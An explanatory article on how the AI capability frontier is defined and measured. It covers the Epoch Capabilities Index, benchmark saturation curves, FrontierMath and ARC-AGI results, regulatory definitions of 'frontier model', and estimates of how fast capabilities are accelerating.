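# The capability frontier of AI: how it is defined, measured and used to set thresholds

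## What people mean by the capability frontier

The capability frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the limit of what AI systems can do at a given time. Researchers use it to track progress. Companies use it to describe how advanced their models are and to decide how closely to guard them, and governments use it to choose which models to regulate. Most discussion concerns large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

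People use "capability frontier" in several senses, which differ, for example, in whether they include unreleased models. On 1 December 2026, the strongest models that anybody could pay to use were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These two led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The strongest model in existence that day may have been an unreleased one, but outsiders had no way to know which model it was.

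The choice was different again for somebody with one dollar to spend per task. Fable 5.2 also came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, but that run cost an average of $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July, had the highest first-try success rate on a set of business workflows, at about 48 cents per successful attempt.

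An AI model can complete an advanced mathematical task and still fail to meet an employer's standard on workplace tasks. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check it. When Hong gave the same model real tasks from Epoch AI's work, it fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

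### Four senses of the word

In its commonest sense the frontier is a running maximum. Suppose every model $m$ has a capability $C(m)$ and appeared on a date $t_m$. The frontier at time $t$ is then the highest capability among all the models that have appeared so far:

$$F(t) = \max_{m:\; t_m \le t} C(m)$$

If the frontier is defined as the highest score any model has reached so far, it can stay flat but cannot fall. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4 set it at 126.2 points in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus raised it only to 126.5. It had reached 150.0 by August 2025, with GPT-5, and 162.5 by June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Two models that followed in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, scored slightly lower, so the frontier stayed at 162.5.

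The record score is also more certain than which model holds it. Fable 5 beat the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.8 points. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be the more capable model.

Economists tend instead to mean the best performance available at each price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, call this the price-performance Pareto frontier. A model is on it if no other model performs better for less. The frontier is therefore a set of models, not necessarily the famous ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, made up much of the frontier at low and middle prices. Closed models mostly held the expensive end, where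 error rates were lowest. Buyers do not always want the most expensive models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, remark that many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2.

Under a third meaning, which concerns tasks instead of models, the frontier is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Anyone who draws this boundary has to decide how often a system must succeed before a task counts as done, and that choice can change how models rank. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gave each model 20 tries at each task and ranked the models by cost per successful attempt, which put GPT-5.6 Sol first and GPT-6 Astra eighth. When it counted only the tasks that a model had completed in all 20 tries, GPT-6 Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped to third. The boundary is also irregular, because AI systems manage some tasks that people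 find very hard and fail at others that people find easy.

A new record on a capability index may move this boundary in some places and hardly at all in others. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), for example, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recommends the larger Fable 5.2 for long, complex or difficult jobs, but expects no appreciable gain over the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

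Lastly, "frontier model" is a legal and regulatory category for models that a law or an official commitment singles out for special duties. Legislators want a threshold that companies can check for themselves, and they have often based it on the amount of computation used in training, so a model can meet it without being the best at anything. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and a United States executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at $10^{26}$.

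### What exists and what the public can use

Both the running maximum and the task boundary depend on which models one counts. A company finishes a model before releasing it, and may never release it, so the frontier inside the laboratories is at least as advanced as the public one.

There are several grades of access between secret and public. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it; organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The safeguards can change what a customer gets. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the earlier version, Fable 5, automatically sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For those requests, a member of the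 public who paid for Fable 5 got the abilities of Opus 4.8, which scores almost five points lower on Epoch AI's index.

Access also changes over time, so the best model available to the public can become less capable, even though the best model ever built cannot. In June 2026, Anthropic presented Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, and so moved the public frontier by changing safeguards. After the launch, the company suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it.

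Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish unreleased models from internally deployed ones, which earlier writers had conflated. An unreleased model is one that only its developer, or almost only its developer, can use. An internally deployed model does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and may also be on public sale. The category of internally deployed models is the useful one for overseeing what AI does inside companies. Unreleased models matter more for determining where the frontier is, and Charnock and colleagues think they may be especially hard for outsiders to assess.

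Nobody outside the companies can continuously measure the gap between the internal and the public frontier. Companies do sometimes share information about unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before releasing it. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose more regularly, with scores on a few public tests and a broad account of how their internal models differ from the ones they sell.

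The gap between companies' internal and public models matters even to someone who cares only about public products. Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal use is "upstream" of release, because if a company's best system speeds up its research, choices that no outsider can examine shape the models it releases later. Some researchers expect the gap to last. Field, Douglas and Krueger, in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asked whether laboratories would keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected that they would and a fifth expected public release. One thought that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models that had learned from it. These are predictions from a small sample, and the interviewees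 also named pressures in the other direction, including the need for revenue, leaks and the habit of boasting.

### How a score comes about

Locating any of these frontiers requires tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a system's score is often the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. Testers usually run a model in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the chance to work in repeated steps. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. If testers do this badly, the score understates what the model can do.

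People who measure the frontier want to know a model's latent capability, which is an ability that nobody observes directly. Statisticians estimate it from scores on many tests, much as a school infers a pupil's grasp of mathematics from many exam answers. Companies and governments then attach consequences to some levels of ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as levels, set in advance, at which a model needs additional safety measures.

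People often quote a score as though it were a property of the model, like its price. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out why it is not. With the notation slightly simplified, the argument is:

$$S = h(\theta;\; b, v, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the score, and $\theta$ is the model's latent capability on the date of the test, which may have several dimensions. The function $h$ turns that capability into a score. It depends on the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$, the procedure $p$ (the prompts and the scaffold), the budget of resources $r$ that the model may use while answering, and the judge $j$ (a person or program that marks the answers). The term $\varepsilon$ is error. Costa uses the equation to show how many things can change $S$ while $\theta$ stays the same, and does not fit it to data.

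A model's score can depend on its budget. To score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens (words or pieces of words), almost four times the median for competing systems, and took 45 minutes on an average task. It might well have scored lower with a tighter limit. The judge can matter too. Costa cites work in which an identical set of answers received different scores when the researchers swapped one AI judge for another. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the test, procedure, budget and judge match, or if somebody has corrected for the differences.

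### Who is ahead and what can be done

Some measures of the frontier are relative and compare models with one another, and others are absolute and compare a model with a task or standard that is independent of other models.

The ECI measures models relative to one another. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares it to the Elo ratings used to rank chess players, which also have no maximum. One can infer from a score of 162 that a model is well ahead of GPT-5, but not that it can do an accountant's job. Hong's comparison with an employee standard is an absolute test, so the same two models can lead the index and fail the test. An ordinary benchmark percentage is also absolute, but only for the tasks in that benchmark.

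The relative and absolute measures can change independently. If every laboratory improves at the same pace, the ranking stays the same while AI becomes able to do more. A company that has fallen to fourth place may still have built something dangerous. The relative measure therefore suits questions about competition but can mislead on questions about safety. Companies nevertheless use both. Capability thresholds are absolute, but OpenAI's safety framework, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, also has a relative trigger that covers any internal AI agent that represents a substantial increase in the capability frontier.

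Which model was the most capable at the start of December 2026 depended on the measure. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index and tied with GPT-6.2 Astra for first place on the ECI. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. They found Google's Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated. Results for the previous pair of models were also mixed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but puts Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 can safely be called the strongest public models of December 2026, though their order is less certain.

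### Where the term came from

The policy meaning of "frontier AI" dates from 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many uses. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

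Anderljung and colleagues used the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Read closely, their definition is absolute, since it depends on what a model might be able to do, and being ahead of all existing models is only a clue that it might be dangerous. They thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They also conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a statute.

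The definitions that spread afterwards were mostly relative. The British government's version, which Caputo quotes, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and companies agreed to very similar wording at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) contrasts "frontier AI" with the related term "general-purpose AI", which stresses the breadth of a model's abilities rather than its position relative to other models.

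Under a relative definition, there is always a frontier, even if every model is harmless. A model also drops out of the category as others overtake it, although it is no less dangerous than before. Under the 2023 definition, the category might be empty, or it might grow to include hundreds of cheap models.

Relative definitions can also be generous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) similarly includes any model no more than a year behind the best. If Epoch AI's index stands in for the range of benchmarks these rules require, GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and faster variant of OpenAI's flagship, would have qualified on 30 June 2026. It scored 149.3 points, compared with 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model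 at least a year old, but was 13 points behind Fable 5.

There is still no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival criteria based on relative capability, risk and training computation, and notes that some people dismiss the term as hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold for size or computation, and extends the term from models to the agents and robots that developers build on them. On that view, the boundary can shift when a developer gives an existing model new tools or wider permissions.

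## How one benchmark locates the frontier, and why it stops working

A benchmark can tell strong models apart only while they get some of its questions right and others wrong. The standard description of this is an S-shaped curve that comes from educational testing. Let $C$ be a model's capability, $D$ the difficulty of the test and $a$ its steepness. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

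Epoch AI fits such a curve to each benchmark in its index, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the same relation for 64 benchmarks. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Each further point of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, $e^a$, but the score cannot exceed 100%, so the curve flattens as it nears that limit.

### Equal progress, shrinking gains

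Suppose that a test has 100 questions, a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1 (made-up numbers, on a scale like that of the ECI). For a model at 170, $a(C-D)$ is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, and the expected score is $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 1/1.135$, or 88%. The same calculation for four models gives:

| Capability | Expected score | Rise in score per extra point of capability | Standard error of the score | The same error in points of capability |
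|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 160 | 73% | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 170 | 88% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 180 | 95% | 0.45 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

The first ten points of capability raise the score by 23 percentage points, the next ten by 15, and the ten after that by 7. Someone who saw only the scores would think progress was slowing.

The last two columns concern sampling error, which arises because a different hundred questions would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which at 50% is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. Dividing by the slope of the curve, $a\,s(1-s)$, converts this into an error in capability. At 50% the slope is 2.5 percentage points per point of capability, so the error is 2 points of capability. At 95% the error in the score is only 2.1 percentage points, but the slope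 has dropped to 0.45, so the error in capability is 4.7 points. The test would need about 550 questions to be as precise at 95% as it is at 50% with 100.

Even 2 points is a lot at the frontier, where four of the leading models of July 2026 were within 1.4 points of one another on the ECI. This imaginary test could not have ranked those four reliably, whatever they scored.

A steeper curve separates similar models better, but over a narrower range. With $a = 0.1$, a model has to gain 59 points of capability to raise its score from 5% to 95%. With $a = 0.2$, it has to gain only 29, so the test is useful for half as long.

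### Floors, ceilings and wrong answers

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. On the invented test, a model at 120 would score 5% and a model at 110 would score 2%. A score of zero is weak evidence of how weak a model is. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem will fail all 68 problems in a set about one time in sixteen. The formula assigns infinite capability to a perfect score and minus infinity to a zero, so Zhu had to change such scores to 99.9% and 0.1% before fitting the curve. Epoch AI gives a model a separate score in a field such as mathematics only if the model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two tests.

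Wrong answer keys lower the maximum score. If a tenth of the keys in the invented test are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and the model at 180 scores 86% instead of 95%. A reader who did not know about the errors would place that model at 168, which is 12 points too low. The same reader would place the model at 150 only 2 points too low, so wrong keys distort estimates most at the frontier.

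FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had many such errors. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version followed on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If each of those faults caused right answers to be marked wrong, no model could have earned more than 62% on the original Tier 4. The corrections raised all the models' scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This suggests that the original version was more reliable for ranking models than for measuring what they could do.

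Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also look like a limit of the technology. In October 2025, Epoch AI used more than a hundred runs with several models to estimate, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, how much of the easier tiers those models could solve with enough attempts. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 alone had scored 87% on the corrected version of those tiers, a result that reflects both better models and a more accurate answer key.

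### The records of recent tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months. In July 2025 the best score was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems that October, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). After corrections to the benchmark, Fable 5 scored 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September 2026 OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% for that model and called the test saturated. The second version has 41 private problems, so a model that scores 98% has solved 40 of them, and a future model can beat that record by only one problem.

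The first and last of these figures come from different editions of the test, so part of the rise is due to the corrections. Even so, the curve must be steep, because the frontier on the ECI rose by about 20 points over the same period, while a climb from 6% to 98% on the invented test would take more than 60.

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it because models had passed 90% on popular older tests, according to their paper with contributors, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the 2,500 questions were chosen from over 70,000 that experts submitted. Human reviewers looked only at the 13,000 or so that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Scores were therefore low at the start because of how the questions were selected. The selection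 may also have let in some errors, because a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that kind of filter.

OpenAI's o1 scored 8% in the early results listed in Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The tools account for some of the gain. Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them and 64.7% with them, according to a model card summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The top score on Scale Labs' own leaderboard is 54.8%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. That is precise for a benchmark, but five models scoring between 44.3% and 46.5% still share second place because their margins overlap.

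The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two ordinary members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. The test came out in March 2025, and its makers' paper that May reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 89.2% for Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 that November.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that have no instructions, and frontier models scored under 1% at launch. On the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and Mowshowitz gives 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. Scores on the standard set-up can therefore still rise, although GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%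 on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

### How common saturation is

These tests are famous, and developers work hard to score well on them. To see how general the pattern is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

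Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S_{\text{index}} = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

$SE_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. By that standard 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

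I would hold that figure loosely, if only because it depends on a choice about test size.

Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with $n$ questions as though it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on 100 questions, the index is 0.93. With the full question count it would be 0.48, which they class as moderate. When they reran the analysis with full counts, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

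The index also omits the second half of the definition because it uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling. A test that all the leading models fail can therefore count as saturated.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, but so were 43% of those released in the previous two years, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore stop being useful at the frontier within two years.

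Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index uses the standard error, which depends on the number of questions. Expert-curated benchmarks were also less saturated than others of similar age. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between open-ended and multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

ARC-AGI, one of the durable, expert-made tests that Akhtar and colleagues single out, has not stayed durable. ARC Prize's results page lists nine entries from September to November 2026 with the same score, 98.5%, on the original version, ARC-AGI-1.

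### What it costs to replace a test

Keeping the questions private is the most common precaution. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, but they studied only four private ones, which is too few to settle the question. FrontierMath is a better example, because models saturated Tier 4 even though nearly all of its questions were private. Secrecy makes a high score more believable by keeping answers out of the training data, but models can still saturate the test by getting better at mathematics.

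OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had seen. However, keeping problems private makes mistakes harder to find, because few outsiders can check them. Humanity's Last Exam, which is public, had a bug bounty in its first months, whereas Epoch AI's large correction of FrontierMath came almost a year after Tier 4 appeared.

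Refreshing a test's questions keeps it useful for longer, but new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. The September 2026 edition of HLE-Rolling, an updated offshoot of Humanity's Last Exam, swaps some easy questions for harder ones. Scale Labs presents it as a test researchers can move to once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. A score of 60% on the new edition is not equivalent to 60% on the old one, and the only way to compare models across editions is to run the older models again. This takes little work when the corrections are small. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* needed two corrections in January 2026, Epoch AI regraded stored answers to one problem and reran the other on every model that had scored above 10%. After the June overhaul, it rescored a selection of notable models, and the rest have results only on the faulty version.

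A harder successor separates the models again, at least for a while. The nine entries that tie on ARC-AGI-1 range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. But such tests are becoming harder to make. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks made of text-only, easily graded questions that human experts can solve in a few hours are obsolete. Test makers now have to give up at least one of those features, by using images, much longer tasks, work that needs human judges, or problems that no human has solved. Each of these changes makes a test slower or more expensive to build.

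Another approach is to build a test whose difficulty can be raised. In MirrorCode, an AI system has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, and the programs range from tiny utilities to ones of about 100,000 lines. Its developer, Tom Adamczewski, said in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. His colleague Greg Burnham was not troubled by early saturation, because a test that models ace on release still shows whether they can do its tasks, and because the science test GPQA, on which its makers spent unusual effort, lasted about two years.

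Epoch AI's successor to Tier 4 shows that a harder test can be too hard to distinguish between models. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to produce a computer-checkable proof or disproof within a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Astra solved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes were not flukes. The four zeros are less informative, since GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored zero here but differ by 13 percentage points on Tier 4. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is 0.78 for these five scores, which counts as high saturation even though the models left 66 of the 68 problems unsolved.

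GPT-6 Astra thus scores near the top of Tier 4 and near the bottom of the Erdős problems, where both curves are flat. The two scores show that the Erdős problems are much harder, but they give only a rough idea of how many points of capability separate the two tests.

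## Combining benchmarks into one scale, and measuring how fast the frontier moves

Researchers can estimate how much harder a nearly unsolved test is than a nearly solved one if they also have results from many other models and tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Epoch AI uses a version of it to produce the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models the index ranks, funded the paper and employed two of its five authors, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

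### Filling the gaps in a table of scores

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, so about four fifths of the cells were empty. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which used a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources whose scaffolds varied.

Ho and colleagues assumed that each test follows the S-shaped curve described above. Each model has one unknown, its capability $C$, and each test has two, its difficulty $D$ and its steepness $a$. That makes 255 unknowns to estimate from 1,324 scores. A standard least-squares program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A mild penalty discourages extreme values.

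The program estimates both the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model from the scores. A test is rated as hard if models that do well on other tests do badly on it, and a model is rated as capable if it does well on hard tests. These estimates depend on each other, so the program has to calculate them together. It doesn't use release dates or information about training, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores.

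Here is an invented example with three models and two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | not taken |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not taken | 50% |

X and Z have no test in common, and comparing 73% with 50% would be meaningless because the tests differ. Model Y makes a comparison possible. Suppose that both tests have a steepness of 0.1. Rearranging the equation for the curve gives the distance between a model and a test:

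$$C-D=\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

On the easy test, X's score of 73% puts it about 10 points above the test's difficulty, and Y's 88% puts it about 20 points above, so Y is 10 points more capable than X. On the hard test, Y's 27% puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, and Z's 50% puts it level with the difficulty. Z is therefore 10 points more capable than Y and 20 points more than X.

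This comparison depends on Y's scores. If a better scaffold had raised Y's score on the hard test to 35%, the test would look easier and Z's lead over X would shrink from 20 points to 16. The steepness of a test also can't be estimated from a single shared model. If the true steepness of the hard test were 0.2, Y would be only 5 points below the test's difficulty, and Z would lead X by 15 points. The method therefore needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer tests.

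Using average scores creates another weakness, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight without any change in the models. Ho and colleagues also think their selection of benchmarks leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and they accept that a single number per model is a simplification.

### Fixing the scale

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 50 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because the curve depends on the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness would also leave them unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose two values to fix the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The ECI instead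 sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

One unit on the paper's scale is roughly 24 ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of 0.84 units, and the same two models are 20 points apart on the ECI.

The paper's method produces one best value for each unknown. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values, and reports the average of these values for each model with a 90% interval. The newer version also allows some tests to be noisier than others and assumes less noise for scores near 0% or 100%, where there is less room to vary. The two fixed models have no uncertainty by definition, so any other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

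A model now qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models with too little informative data, but it could also exclude a strong model with nearly all its scores close to perfect. The index therefore needs a supply of hard tests to keep measuring the strongest models.

Raw gains on different benchmarks are not comparable, because the benchmarks differ in fitted steepness. Epoch AI estimates that ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But a model must gain about 13 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so the same increase in score represents much more progress on WeirdML.

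### How fast the record rises

To measure how fast the frontier moves, researchers usually fit a straight line to the scores of record-setting models only. Companies also release many small, cheap models, so a line through all models would partly measure changes in what companies choose to sell.

Ho and colleagues found that the record rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and converts to roughly 13 ECI points. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, based on 13 record-setting models.

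These two figures are less similar than they look, because the paper's average combines a slow early period with a faster later one. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the best fit placed the bend at April 2024. The rate then rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. Epoch AI found almost the same change in the index itself, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. That analysis used scores from as early as December 2021, and those from before 2023 are very uncertain.

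The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the record score among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rose by only 6 points a year.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. It did this for the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML.

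On all measures except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so it is unclear whether progress moved to a faster steady pace or is still speeding up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while companies have recently trained their models for different conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Other abilities may not have sped up by the same factor.

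Fitting only to records gives small improvements the same weight as large ones. GPT-5 Pro, for example, set a record in October 2025 by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. Record scores are also probably a little too high, because luck helps a model set a record. More frequent releases can make the record seem to rise faster simply by adding data points. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and again with daily values instead of one value per release. Both checks supported its broad conclusions.

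A trend line can also miss a change that is about to happen. Ho and colleagues showed that a line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose that date as a near-worst case because reasoning models were about to appear.

Something similar happened to the ECI trend in November 2026. The line Epoch AI had fitted to the September data gave about 168 for the second week of November, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the line. Hong reported soon afterwards that GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top of the index with roughly the same score.

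Some of that lead may come from changes in the scale. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the later newsletter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's analysis. If the scores of all the recent leaders have risen by 3 points since the September fit, half of Fable 5.2's lead over the line comes from the rescaling.

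### Anthropic's test for acceleration

Anthropic had to judge a similar jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes how the company tested whether the pace of progress had changed. It built its own version of the index from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, so these scores are not directly comparable with the ECI.

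Anthropic included only those of its models that had advanced its frontier, each in its highest-scoring configuration. It fitted a two-piece line with a break at a chosen model and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed. Anthropic repeated the calculation with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

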